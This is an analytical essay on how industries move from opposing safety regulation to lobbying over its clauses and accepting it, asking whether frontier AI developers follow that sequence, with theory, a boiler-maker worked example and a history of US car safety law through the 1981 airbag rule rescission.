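# How industries respond to mandatory safety regulation, and whether AI developers follow the pattern

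## The claimed sequence and how to recognise each step

Mandatory safety regulation imposes legal duties meant to reduce the harm a product or activity does, with penalties for firms that break them. Examples include rules that require car makers to fit seat belts and rules that keep a medicine off the market until a regulator approves it. Industries often object when they first face such a rule, and a common account holds that their objections follow a pattern. In this account, an industry first opposes the law outright. Once some law looks certain, it lobbies over particular clauses. It eventually tolerates the regime, having won over its more moderate critics along the way. The account now has a new application because lawmakers in Europe and the United States are writing binding rules for artificial intelligence.

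A voluntary pledge differs from a law in what happens when a firm stops complying, even if the wording is the same. A company that has promised to test its products before release can drop the promise when a competitor gets ahead, though usually with some embarrassment. If a statute requires the test, an official can fine the company or stop the sale. Carroll (1979), in *A Three-Dimensional Conceptual Model of Corporate Performance*, described how the public's expectation that businesses make safe products later became a legal requirement in the United States, through the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Firms use pledges to prevent that change, so a pledge alone is not evidence that a firm has accepted regulation. Penna and Geels (2014), in *Climate change and the slow reorientation of the American car industry (1979–2012)*, place this tactic at the stage when legislators begin to hold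 hearings and companies reply that rules are unnecessary because they will act voluntarily.

In AI, the relevant companies are the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested starting from the amount of computing power used in training. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, but they wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed licences and a supervisory authority with power to punish. The paper did not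 commit their employers to these views, but staff at these companies were arguing for binding rules as early as 2023, which does not fit well with a sequence that begins with industry opposition.

### Where a firm can fight a rule

A firm can contest a safety rule in the legislature, before an agency, in the courts and at elections. In the legislature, its lobbyists meet members and their staff, testify at hearings and supply draft wording. Most safety statutes leave details such as test methods, deadlines and reporting forms to an agency, which gives a firm that lost in the legislature another chance to narrow the duty. In the United States, the agency usually publishes a draft rule, takes comments and then issues a final version. In court, the firm can ask a judge to strike down the statute or to find that the agency exceeded its powers. It can also try to change who is elected to the legislature.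 In the United States, it can do this through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

Industry also puts pressure on officials indirectly, through academics and the media. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and influence over the media in 7.

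Much of this activity leaves no public record, so the industry with the most visible opposition is not necessarily the most resistant. In *The temporal evolution of resistance strategies during low-carbon transitions*, Geels, Smith Stegen and colleagues (2026) studied car makers and electric vehicles from 1990 to 2025. They found that American firms attacked policies openly, including through lawsuits, while German and Japanese firms relied more on lobbying and consultation out of public view. Counting lawsuits would have missed most of what the German firms did.

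In a federal country, a firm can also turn to the national legislature and seek preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law. Suppose a state requires an outside safety audit every year, and Congress then passes a law requiring one every three years. If the federal law is a floor, meaning a minimum, the state's annual requirement stands. If it is a ceiling, the annual requirement no longer applies, and firms in that state need an audit only every three years. A ceiling that comes with no federal requirement in effect repeals the state law. A company that asks for "one national standard" could mean a floor or a ceiling, and the difference is clear only from the text of the proposal.

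### The three steps and their signs

Earlier models resemble the three-step claim but end differently. Carroll set out a scale of corporate responses to social demands, running from reaction through defence and accommodation to "proaction", and matched it with another author's list that runs from "Fight all the way" to "Lead the industry". Penna and Geels's model arranges similar responses into five phases over time, in which firms neglect a problem, defend themselves against critics, hedge, diversify into new technology and finally reorient. Cambridge University Press' *A Snowball’s Chance in Hell?* cites a 2011 model in which business opposition to climate rules snowballs into support once enough firms have changed sides.

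Geels and colleagues are less hopeful. In the general playbook they propose, industries first ignore or deny the problem, then weaken policies and targets, and finally slow the pace of change while asking for public money. The car makers they studied were still resisting in the last period, even after investing heavily in electric vehicles. If that is typical, the third step of the popular claim is quieter resistance rather than real acceptance.

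Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that advocates regulation, has described a shorter version of the sequence for AI. In the institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*, she argues that public scepticism has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose every rule, and that their next best option is to take charge of regulation themselves. Her account covers the move from the first step to the second, but doesn't address whether a third follows.

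Testing any of these versions requires signs that an outsider can check. The table uses working definitions. No statute sets them, and another author could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | What the firm asks for | What it funds | Whether it sues | What it does when someone offers repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opposition**: seeking to have no law, or to have an existing law repealed | A vote against the bill, repeal, or a federal ceiling with nothing beneath it | Coalitions against the law, candidates who promise to block it, research that casts doubt on the harm | Yes, against the law as a whole | Campaigns for it |
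| **Issue-specific lobbying**: accepting that some law will exist and working to change named clauses | A higher threshold, a later deadline, lighter audits, a cap on liability | Lobbyists and trade associations that draft amendments and file technical comments | Sometimes, over one clause or an agency's reading of it | Bargains, or stays silent |
| **Accommodation**: complying, planning around the regime and no longer seeking repeal | Clear guidance and steady enforcement | Compliance staff, testing, redesign of products | Rarely, and then over its own penalty | Declines to help, and may defend the rule |

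A company's requests to legislators change at each step. Suppose a legislator proposes that an independent inspector test every boiler before sale, and a boiler maker called Aldous & Pike objects. During the opposition step, the company writes to her, "Our safety record shows that this bill is unnecessary, and we urge you to vote against it." A year later, when most legislators support the bill, the company lobbies over its clauses, writing, "We share the aims of the bill and ask you to exempt domestic boilers and delay the start by two years." Once it has accommodated the new law, it writes, "We have hired our inspectors and planned next year's production around the Act, and we ask you not to reopen it."

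The middle letter is the hardest to classify because a firm can destroy a law by amending it. In Wei and colleagues' interviews, the industry efforts to weaken the European Union's AI Act included requests for a very broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold for defining an advanced model. Either change could be a reasonable adjustment or could leave no one covered by the law. A workable test is to ask whether the law would still require the firm to do anything, under threat of a penalty, if every amendment it wants were passed. If not, the firm is opposing the law, even if its letter is friendly.

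A firm's place in the table also depends on what its trade associations do. Penna and Geels describe a phase in which trade associations keep contesting a policy in public while individual members explore the new technology and its markets. A firm that praises a rule but pays an association to fight it belongs under opposition, unless it has publicly broken with the association over that rule.

One label cannot cover a whole company. Geels and colleagues compare car makers' conduct to multi-dimensional chess, because the same firm builds battery plants and lobbies against sales targets in the same year. It makes more sense to label one firm's position on one law at one time. The order of the steps can also vary. *Cyclical path*, a short web page, quotes an earlier paper by Penna and Geels on issues that halt when pressure weakens, skip phases under intense pressure, or go back and forth.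 These variations are plausible, but a sequence that may stop, skip or reverse fits any history, so the claim can be tested only if some behaviour counts against it. That has to include a firm supporting a binding rule from the start, or seeking repeal again after years of compliance. It also has to include a firm asking for tougher rules to burden its rivals, which Penna and Geels expect of some firms with a head start.

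### What accommodation can be confused with

A firm that has accepted a strong rule, which is accommodation, looks much the same from outside as a firm that has weakened one, because both comply and neither campaigns for repeal. The second case is regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces the definition from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's book on the subject, which says regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests by the industry's own intent and action. Wei and colleagues likewise require both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. To tell capture from accommodation, one has to examine the rule itself, including what it still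 requires and whether anyone enforces it.

Capture is hard to recognise. Carpenter acknowledges in ProMarket that there are no agreed measurements or warning signs for it, and suggests reading the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works when an agency drifts from its mandate, but helps much less when the industry shaped the statute. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but there was little agreement beyond that. Capture also comes in degrees, and Moss and Carpenter reject the old view that powerful incumbents always buy their regulators and always ruin the public interest.

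In AI policy, people use "capture" to describe two opposite fears. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes up the economist George Stigler's argument that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, and concludes that laws written for a particular technology will entrench companies like Google and Facebook. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried instead that rules would be too weak to matter or that there would be none, and most did not think capture had already happened in the United States. Accusations of capture need as much checking as denials, because companies can exploit this confusion by alleging capture to defeat a rule. The forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* uses its title as the name for this tactic.

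Temporary support can also be mistaken for accommodation. A firm may back a rule because it serves the firm's economic interest (sincere support), or back a rule it would rather not have because it fears a worse one or a loss of reputation (strategic support). Strategic support can end when the threat that produced it passes. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses AI companies of dropping their support in this way. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a Senate hearing in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and, by the institute's account, was lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. Taken alone, the example proves less than the institute suggests, since a person can favour regulation and still lobby against a particular provision (issue-specific lobbying). A better test comes when political conditions change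 and repeal becomes achievable. A firm that leaves the rule alone at that point has accommodated. Until a firm has faced that test, its support could be either kind.

### Co-optation, persuasion and alliance

The last part of the claim concerns mainstream advocates, meaning groups that press for regulation through negotiation and law-making and that officials and firms accept as partners in talks. A firm co-opts these groups when it draws them into a relationship of access, money or shared work that leads them to weaken or drop demands without an equal concession in return. Field researchers have traced how this happens inside particular movements. By this definition, the signs are an earlier demand, a later and weaker one, a relationship that began in between, and little conceded by the firm.

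Honest persuasion can produce the same change of position. An advocate who learns that a proposed test does not detect the danger should stop asking for it, even if a company engineer supplied the evidence. The difference is whether the advocate can state the reason publicly and whether people with no tie to the firm find it convincing. In an alliance, the advocate need not back down at all. In Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" model, as summarised by the R Street Institute, an industry that stands to profit from a rule joins a public-interest group that wants it on principle. The institute adds that such partnerships need not be cynical, since people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns.

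These distinctions are harder to apply to AI, because many of the advocates and companies have common origins. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on why the AI safety movement does not simply fight the AI companies, points out that supporters of AI safety started the leading companies for safety reasons, and gives the example of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. An advocate who is on good terms with a developer may have held the same views before the developer existed. Friendship is therefore weak evidence of co-optation, and so is a grant or a seat on a panel unless the advocate's demands changed afterwards. But long-standing ties can also keep advocates from ever making a demand, and comparing their demands before and after will not reveal that.

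### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a firm might stop fighting a rule, but not how often firms do. Case histories establish the order of events over decades, but historians tend to choose industries that ended up with a law. Geels and colleagues also warn that their three national cases influenced one another. Motives are clearest in internal company documents, but these mostly become public through litigation or leaks, so the companies we can read about may be unusually bad ones. Field researchers can observe an advocacy group as it changes its mind, but they can follow only a few groups at a time. Statistics cover many more firms, but only include what was recorded, such as disclosed lobbying and donations, and leave out private conversations. A well-run experiment can isolate a cause, but usually in a much smaller setting with far lower stakes than a fight over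 a law that could cost a company billions.

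## Theory: why a firm would stop fighting a rule

A firm may stop fighting a safety rule because it no longer expects to win, or because the rule now serves its interests. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) builds a theory of business lobbying on this difference and applies it to three decades of US climate politics.

### Four positions a firm can take

Vormedal and Meckling distinguish a firm's interest from its public position. The firm's interest, which is mostly profit, determines how it ranks possible policies. Its position also depends on which of those policies legislators might pass. A firm's support is sincere when it backs the policy it ranks highest, and strategic when it backs a lower-ranked one because its first choice has no chance of passing.

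They then ask whether reform is in the firm's interest and whether the political environment (the overall leaning of policymakers, other interest groups and the public) favours it.

| | Politics against reform | Politics in favour of reform |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm's interest against reform** | Opposition | Strategic support |
| **Firm's interest in favour of reform** | Non-participation | Sincere support |

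Non-participation is the least obvious of these. A firm that would profit from a law may still keep quiet when the law has little chance of passing, because campaigning is costly and would probably achieve nothing. The table builds on Meckling's *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (2015), whose two dimensions were a policy's effect on the firm and the regulatory pressure the firm perceived. Meckling called strategic support "hedging", which fits because the firm supports a cheaper law to insure itself against a costly one.

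No cell describes a firm that dislikes a law but obeys it and does not try to change it, which is often how firms accommodate regulation. To explain this behavior, we also need to know how much the firm has already spent on compliance.

### What moves a firm between positions

Political change can lead a firm to switch from opposing a rule to supporting it strategically, even though its interest stays the same. In the 1990s, the European Commission and Parliament called for drastic cuts in the heavy-metal stabilisers used in PVC plastic, and the industry began lobbying for self-regulation to prevent them. Activists can have a similar effect by threatening a firm's reputation. Vormedal and Meckling cite food retailers, who came to support restrictions on imports of genetically modified food in the mid-1990s because they feared losing consumers' trust. Firms also copy one another, so each company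 that changes sides makes it more awkward for the rest to keep opposing the rule.

A change in policy can change a firm's interests. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 and 1990 set much more lenient sulphur dioxide limits for existing power plants than for new ones, which gave many coal-burning companies a reason to want the Act extended. Firms can also learn from experience that a policy benefits them, as American and European airlines did when "open skies" agreements raised demand for flights. A firm already bound by a rule at home may want its foreign competitors bound too. German car makers, for example, lobbied for Europe-wide emissions rules after Germany required them to fit catalytic converters.

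Market change, especially new technology, can have the same result. Large urban textile producers in England came to support the Factory Act of 1833, which banned child labour and limited working hours, as they replaced water mills with steam-powered equipment. Their smaller competitors still used water power and depended on child workers and longer hours.

Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to be fragile because it depends on the political environment. If an election removes the threat of a harsher law, the firm no longer needs insurance and can go back to opposition. Sincere support should be more forceful and last longer, because a change of government does not by itself alter which policy is most profitable. It can still end when the market changes. American footwear manufacturers, for example, stopped lobbying for trade barriers in the late 1980s, by which time they had outsourced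 their labour-intensive work and were importing components themselves.

The weak point in the theory's account of policy change is its assumption that opponents cannot repeal the law while firms are adapting to it. If repeal looks likely in the first year, a sensible firm will delay its investments and will not develop an interest in protecting the law.

*Breaking ranks* (Drahos 2025) revises the model based on a study of how oil and gas companies responded to proposed US methane rules between 2014 and 2021. Drahos found that firms can feign opposition as well as support. An executive told him that companies avoid letting one issue compromise their ability to affect others in the industry, so a company that would quietly welcome a rule may join its trade association in opposing it. Drahos calls this strategic opposition, and it replaces non-participation in Vormedal and Meckling's model.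 He also argues that a firm's real interests can include its reputation. A careful company suffers when a careless competitor damages the industry's reputation, and may want a law that restrains the competitor even if the law burdens it too.

### Whether the support is feigned

Political scientists had already argued over why businesses supported the welfare state. As Vormedal and Meckling recount, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson held that employers who backed moderate welfare programmes would have preferred none, but were in a weak political position and wanted to prevent something more radical. Peter Swenson replied that employers supported welfare programmes because they could benefit from them.

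Both sides can accept that the employers spoke in favour of the programmes. They disagree about what the employers would have chosen without pressure. Public statements cannot settle this, because an employer who supported the programmes only under pressure would also have reason to sound enthusiastic. To deal with this problem, Vormedal and Meckling estimate from a firm's assets what it stands to gain or lose, and check whether it takes the same position in different political settings.

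Their model includes both the strategic support that Hacker and Pierson describe and the sincere support that Swenson describes. This seems right to me, but it doesn't show which was more common. The histories they cite also differ. German business opposed welfare programmes, then supported them strategically, and later tried to contain them. In the United States, insurers, employers and health-care providers defended the Affordable Care Act when opponents challenged it in the Supreme Court, largely because they had already invested in complying with it.

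### A worked example

A firm can change its position without changing its view of regulation, as a simple calculation shows. For Aldous & Pike, the imaginary boiler maker that faced an inspection bill, a strict law would cost 100 in any unit of money, a moderate law 40, and a campaign against the strict law 10. If the company campaigns, the strict law still passes with probability *p*, and otherwise there is no law. If it backs the moderate law instead, that law is certain to pass.

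Fighting therefore costs 10 for the campaign plus, on average, 100 × *p* for the law. The company should back the moderate law when

10 + 100*p* > 40, which means *p* > 0.3.

If the strict law has an even chance of passing, fighting costs 60 on average and the moderate law costs 40, so Aldous & Pike writes to the legislator in support of the moderate law. If a favorable election then lowers *p* to 0.1, fighting costs only 20 on average, and the company returns to opposition. The cost of complying with each law hasn't changed, and neither has the company's opinion of inspectors. This is why Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to be reversible.

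Suppose instead that the moderate law passes and the company starts to comply. At first, repeal would save it 40, so a repeal campaign costing 10 is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-four chance of success. Two years later, the company has spent 30 of the 40 on test rigs and redesigned valves, and can't get that money back. Repeal would now save it only the remaining 10, which is what the campaign costs, so the company has no reason to campaign even if it is certain to win.

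By this point Aldous & Pike has accommodated the law but has no reason to defend it. It would have one if, for example, some competitors had not yet bought their test rigs and would undercut its prices without the law. Past spending explains why a firm stops fighting a law, but a firm that goes to court to protect one usually does so because of its competitors.

Whether a cost recurs also matters. A firm buys a test rig once, but an annual audit or a delay before every product launch keeps costing it money, which repeal would save. Firms should therefore be more willing to accept rules that require equipment than rules that keep slowing them down. Their owners' patience probably matters too. Finnegan and Meckling (2026) found in *Fighting the Future* that the US firms most exposed to short-term investors opposed climate policy more. They attribute this to pressure on such firms to avoid immediate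 costs, even those that pay off later.

The example favors compromise by assuming that backing the moderate law carries no risk. A firm may reasonably refuse a compromise it could afford if it fears that supporting a rule, or opposing it too weakly, will help bring about a worse one. Drahos found that firms do worry about this danger, which he calls precipitation risk. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that legislators take the company's support as encouragement and pass the strict law. Backing the moderate law then costs 52 on average (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100), and the company should keep fighting until *p* exceeds 0.42.

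### Firms that gain from the rule

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that industries usually benefit from regulation, unlike the boiler maker, who only loses from it. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that industries seek regulation because the state can compel people and companies cannot. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer keeping out competitors to receiving subsidies, since a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

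Stigler's statistical evidence was thinner. He showed that in the early 1930s, US states set looser weight limits for trucks where railway journeys were longer. He inferred that railways had obtained tight limits where journeys were short and trucks competed with them most. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay another explanation, that states with long railway journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, which would also make heavy trucks less dangerous there. They add that businesses have often fought costly rules and lost, especially over the consumer and environmental laws of Stigler's time. Stigler acknowledged that some regulation burdens an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but called it exceptional. His theory therefore explains the airline board better than it explains safety laws that an industry opposed for years.

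A narrower version applies more easily to safety rules. A rule that raises every firm's costs can still benefit one firm if its competitors' costs rise by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) developed this idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a rule costs a large manufacturer $1 per unit and its competitors $3, and the market price rises by $2. The manufacturer earns $1 more on each unit it sells, while its competitors earn $1 less. As Hviid and Olczak explain in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, raising competitors' costs is a more credible strategy than selling at a loss to drive them out, because it can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business.

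Many of the costs of complying with a safety rule are fixed, meaning they do not grow with the firm. If a rule requires a testing laboratory and a legal team that together cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenues of $10 billion spends 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them. A company with revenues of $100 million spends 20 per cent, which may well be more than its entire profit. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), the economist Sam Peltzman argues that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close. He accepts that such rules may still improve health or safety on balance.

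Critics make the same charge against AI companies that ask for regulation, but the arithmetic shows only that a large firm may have a motive. Legislators can exempt small firms or give them lighter duties, and Stigler himself observed that small firms often do well in politics. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

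Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory describes an alliance between those who profit from a rule and those who support it on principle. The name comes from laws that restricted alcohol. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made more money while the laws were in force. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, observed that people often want relief through regulation rather than from it. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he lists what industry and labour want protection from, including competition, technological change and losses that threaten profits and jobs. He later called the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it doesn't predict which industries will find moral allies.

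### Agencies that weaken with age

A firm may also stop fighting because the agency has stopped pressing it. The political scientist Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) has a chapter on the life cycle of regulatory commissions. His theory, as *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) summarises it, is that agencies become rigid as they age, lose general political support and end up captured. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) describes how this could happen. A popular movement pushes the legislature to create an agency, and then fades. The industry is then the only group rewarding politicians for what the agency does, so the agency begins to serve the industry.

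*Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) raises two objections to Bernstein's account. The first is that it doesn't explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency was too weak to prevent its creation. The second is that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, followed the reverse of Bernstein's order. Its original statute helped to support the railways' cartels, and later amendments were, if anything, less favourable to the railways. Weingast's account doesn't answer the second objection, but it answers the first fairly well, because the industry need not have grown stronger if the movement that defeated it has dispersed.

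Weingast himself thought that an agency in decline can recover when the public takes an interest again. He tested this on the budgets of agencies in five areas of regulation, reasoning that an agency needs more money to serve an unorganised public than to serve an organised industry. His cyclical model fitted better than Bernstein's or Stigler's in every area except food and drugs, where none of the three fitted well. He called the results tentative. If he was right, an industry that has stopped fighting an inactive agency may start again when the agency becomes active.

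Bernstein also gave a more innocent reason for good relations between firms and safety agencies. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), he wrote that their interests tend to converge in health and safety because no firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. That is true, but a firm that wants a safe reactor can still object to paying for another backup pump.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

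When repeal becomes possible, a firm whose support was strategic should go back to opposing the law. A firm that profits from the law should defend it publicly and pay for lawyers if necessary. A firm that has only sunk money into compliance should neither oppose the law nor defend it.

The date of a firm's first request for a rule also helps distinguish these explanations. If the firm asked before any legislator had threatened a rule, Stigler's theory or raising rivals' costs is the better explanation. If it asked only after a stricter bill had gained support, hedging is more likely. The date is less useful where firms can see a threat coming long before anyone introduces a bill.

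An exemption for small competitors is another test. A firm that wants to burden its rivals should oppose the exemption, even if its own duties stay the same. A firm that is hedging has much less reason to care. Some firms may oppose the exemption because small companies can also make dangerous products, so a further test is whether the firm would accept an exemption limited to small companies with low-risk products. This kind of amendment can also distinguish Yandle's Baptists from his bootleggers. The Baptists should still support a law that keeps its safety benefit after an amendment removes the industry's commercial advantage, while the bootleggers should lose interest.

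How an industry divides over a rule also suggests why companies support it. If costs drive support, companies that can comply cheaply should support the rule first, while the others continue to oppose it. If politics drives support, companies with very different costs should change sides at about the same time, soon after an election or a court ruling. Drahos expects a mixed pattern, in which an industry splits when stakeholders press companies that can comply cheaply, and unites behind a rule only once nearly everyone believes it is inevitable.

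If Bernstein's theory is right, inspections and penalties should decline as public attention fades, and the industry's complaints should decline with them. If firms have instead adapted to the rule, the complaints should stop while enforcement stays as strict as before. Telling the two explanations apart requires decades of evidence about the agency because, as Weingast pointed out, an agency that serves its industry today may have done so from the start or may have begun later.

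## A long case history: US car makers and safety law, 1900 to 1995

Congress passed the first federal car safety law in 1966, after manufacturers had resisted one for most of a decade. They accepted the Act fairly quickly, but then spent more than fifteen years fighting a single rule that officials wrote under it, which required cars to protect people who were not wearing seat belts.

*Societal problems and industry reorientation* (Geels and Penna, 2015) uses this history to refine a general model of how industries respond to social problems. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) follows the airbag in more detail. Albaum admits he isn't neutral. He sat for eighteen years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading supporter of airbags that also supported his study.

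### The five phases of the model

Penna and Geels call their model the Dialectic Issue LifeCycle. "Dialectic" refers to the struggle between an industry and the people pressing it to change. This struggle moves an issue from one phase to the next.

In phase 1, activists raise a problem whose causes are still uncertain, and the industry ignores it or plays it down. In phase 2, the activists build a movement and the public begins to worry. Politicians express concern and set up committees, which commits them to very little. Firms respond jointly through trade associations, dispute the activists' claims and make small technical changes. Meanwhile, outsiders such as suppliers and foreign competitors start developing more ambitious solutions.

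Phase 3 begins when legislators hold formal hearings. Firms promise voluntary action and stress the cost and difficulty of anything more. They tell the public that radical solutions are unfeasible, but may explore them privately in case a law passes anyway. In phase 4, public concern grows until leading politicians take up the problem and pass a law with real force. An agency then has to implement the law, and the industry fights the agency too. Some firms also start investing seriously in the new technology, and firms may stop opposing regulation together if one of them expects to get ahead of the others.

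In phase 5, the problem changes what ordinary customers buy, either because their views have changed or because of taxes, subsidies or regulations. Firms then move fully to the new technology and come to see solving the problem as part of their purpose. Geels and Penna, in a passage on the web page *DILC Phase 5 Spillovers to the task environment and industry ‘recreation’*, add that this is unlikely unless it also makes economic sense.

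The source of the pressure explains the order. Activists and hearings threaten an industry's reputation, and it can respond with lobbying and public relations. A binding law or a change in demand threatens its sales, so the industry needs different products. Penna and Geels think firms delay changing their products as long as they can because they have already committed their factories, skills and beliefs to the old technology.

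The popular three-step claim has no equivalent of phase 5, because its last step requires only that firms accept the law. Penna and Geels think a full change also requires customer demand.

### Blaming the driver

The car industry's first request to Congress was for national regulation of cars. According to Albaum, the manufacturers' association and the American Automobile Association lobbied hard for it in the first decade of the twentieth century. They lost interest as state laws became more alike, which suggests they wanted uniform rules more than strict ones.

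For the next half-century, most people who worked on road safety tried to change how people drove. Police officers, driving teachers and the National Safety Council called for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving, and assumed that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. In 1936, a conference appointed by President Roosevelt concluded instead that engineering would protect drivers from their own mistakes better than law enforcement could. It asked manufacturers to change their cars voluntarily, but they ignored the request.

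Doctors did the most to change this view. They treated people injured in a "second collision", in which a person hits the inside of the car after the car has hit something else. A padded dashboard or a door that stays shut can make this collision less harmful, whoever caused the crash. In 1955 the American Medical Association's delegates asked the President to seek a law creating a national body to approve and regulate the construction of cars.

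Manufacturers responded with small changes, roughly as expected in phase 2. They fitted safer door latches after researchers at Cornell linked deaths to people being thrown from cars, and began to offer seat belts as an option. Between 1951 and 1961, the chief engineer of the insurer Liberty Mutual led a more ambitious project, which built two prototype cars designed to let people survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles per hour. Car makers ignored or mocked the prototypes.

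Ford's behaviour fits the model less well. Its 1956 marketing campaign focused on safety, and its cars came with better door latches as standard and belts and padding as options. Chevrolet far outsold Ford in the early part of that model year, Ford quietly changed its advertising, and many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell". The evidence for this was weak, since people had plenty of other reasons to prefer a Chevrolet. Demand for the belts far exceeded what Ford had planned for, and some of its executives thought sales would have been even lower without the campaign. But the slogan gave the industry a commercial reason to resist safety regulation for decades.

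### From opposition to bargaining in 1966

In 1958 Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, introduced a bill to stop manufacturers from shipping cars without "reasonable safety devices", but it did not pass. A year later he held hearings on a much narrower bill, covering only cars that the federal government bought. The industry called even this bill unnecessary, and it did not become law until 1964.

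Nader (1959), in *The Safe Car You Can't Buy*, brought the doctors' argument to general readers. He listed doors that flew open, badly secured seats and pointed knobs on instrument panels, and complained that the country was preoccupied with the causes of accidents rather than of injuries. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* followed in late 1965, after a Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff held hearings that summer. There, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors how much they had spent on safety research in 1964. They answered $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. The company later said the correct figure was $193 million, but television had already broadcast the first answer. Road deaths were also rising quickly, from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966.

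President Johnson proposed a federal safety law in March 1966. The manufacturers offered to write voluntary standards jointly instead, if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Then it emerged that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, including his personal life and his attitude toward Jews. The company's president apologised to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee. In April the manufacturers' association dropped its opposition, and Lloyd Cutler, a well-connected Washington lawyer, began negotiating for the industry.

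Judging by the signs in the table of steps, the manufacturers moved from opposition to issue-specific lobbying at this point. Until April they wanted no binding federal standards, but then they began bargaining over clauses and apparently got the prevention of property damage removed from the bill's aims. Congress also voted down criminal penalties for breaking the standards, the only point that both houses had to settle on the floor. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act then passed without a dissenting vote, and Johnson signed it in September.

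The detectives probably affected the timing more than the outcome. Before the bill had a hearing, two senior senators had announced that they would make it stronger. The Act also benefited the industry by displacing state standards that conflicted with federal ones, since companies that mass-produced cars had good reason to fear fifty different sets of rules. And it required standards to specify how well a car must perform rather than how to build it, a concession that manufacturers had been requesting since at least 1959 and that later gave them a way to avoid the airbag.

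### The fight over passive restraints

A passive restraint, such as an airbag or a belt that moves into place automatically, protects people in a crash without their having to do anything. The idea appealed to William Haddon, the public health doctor who became the first head of the federal safety agency. He thought measures work better when they don't depend on the public's continued cooperation. The agency's early standards required manufacturers to fit ordinary seat belts, but few people wore them.

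Officials proposed the first passive restraint rule around 1970 and then revised and delayed it for years. Ford and General Motors had helped develop airbags, and General Motors sold some until 1976, but both companies came to oppose a requirement. In 1977 Brock Adams, President Carter's transportation secretary, issued a version that would apply to large cars from September 1981 and to smaller ones later.

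In 1980 the president of General Motors offered to sell airbags as an option in the company's large cars for three model years if the government delayed the rule and applied it first to small cars, a market that Japanese manufacturers and Volkswagen dominated. This was issue-specific lobbying, and it would also have put the earliest costs on foreign competitors. A compromise that included parts of the offer failed in the House of Representatives by three votes that December. Its supporters planned a last attempt, but a senator blocked it, and Nader refused to help change the senator's mind because the deal weakened the bumper standard. Nader may have misjudged this, since a new administration would have found it harder to repeal an Act of Congress than an agency's rule.

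The companies got a chance to have the rule repealed a few weeks later, when Ronald Reagan took office promising to cut regulation. All three big American manufacturers asked the government to drop or reconsider it. General Motors said that prompt repeal would let it avoid most of a $285 million investment in automatic belts. In October 1981 Raymond Peck, the new head of the safety agency, rescinded the rule. He reasoned that manufacturers would meet it in 99 per cent of cars by fitting automatic belts that were easy to detach, and that people who detached them would use them no more than ordinary belts. Joan Claybrook, who had run the agency under Carter, objected that this let car makers defeat a rule by choosing the worst way to comply with it.

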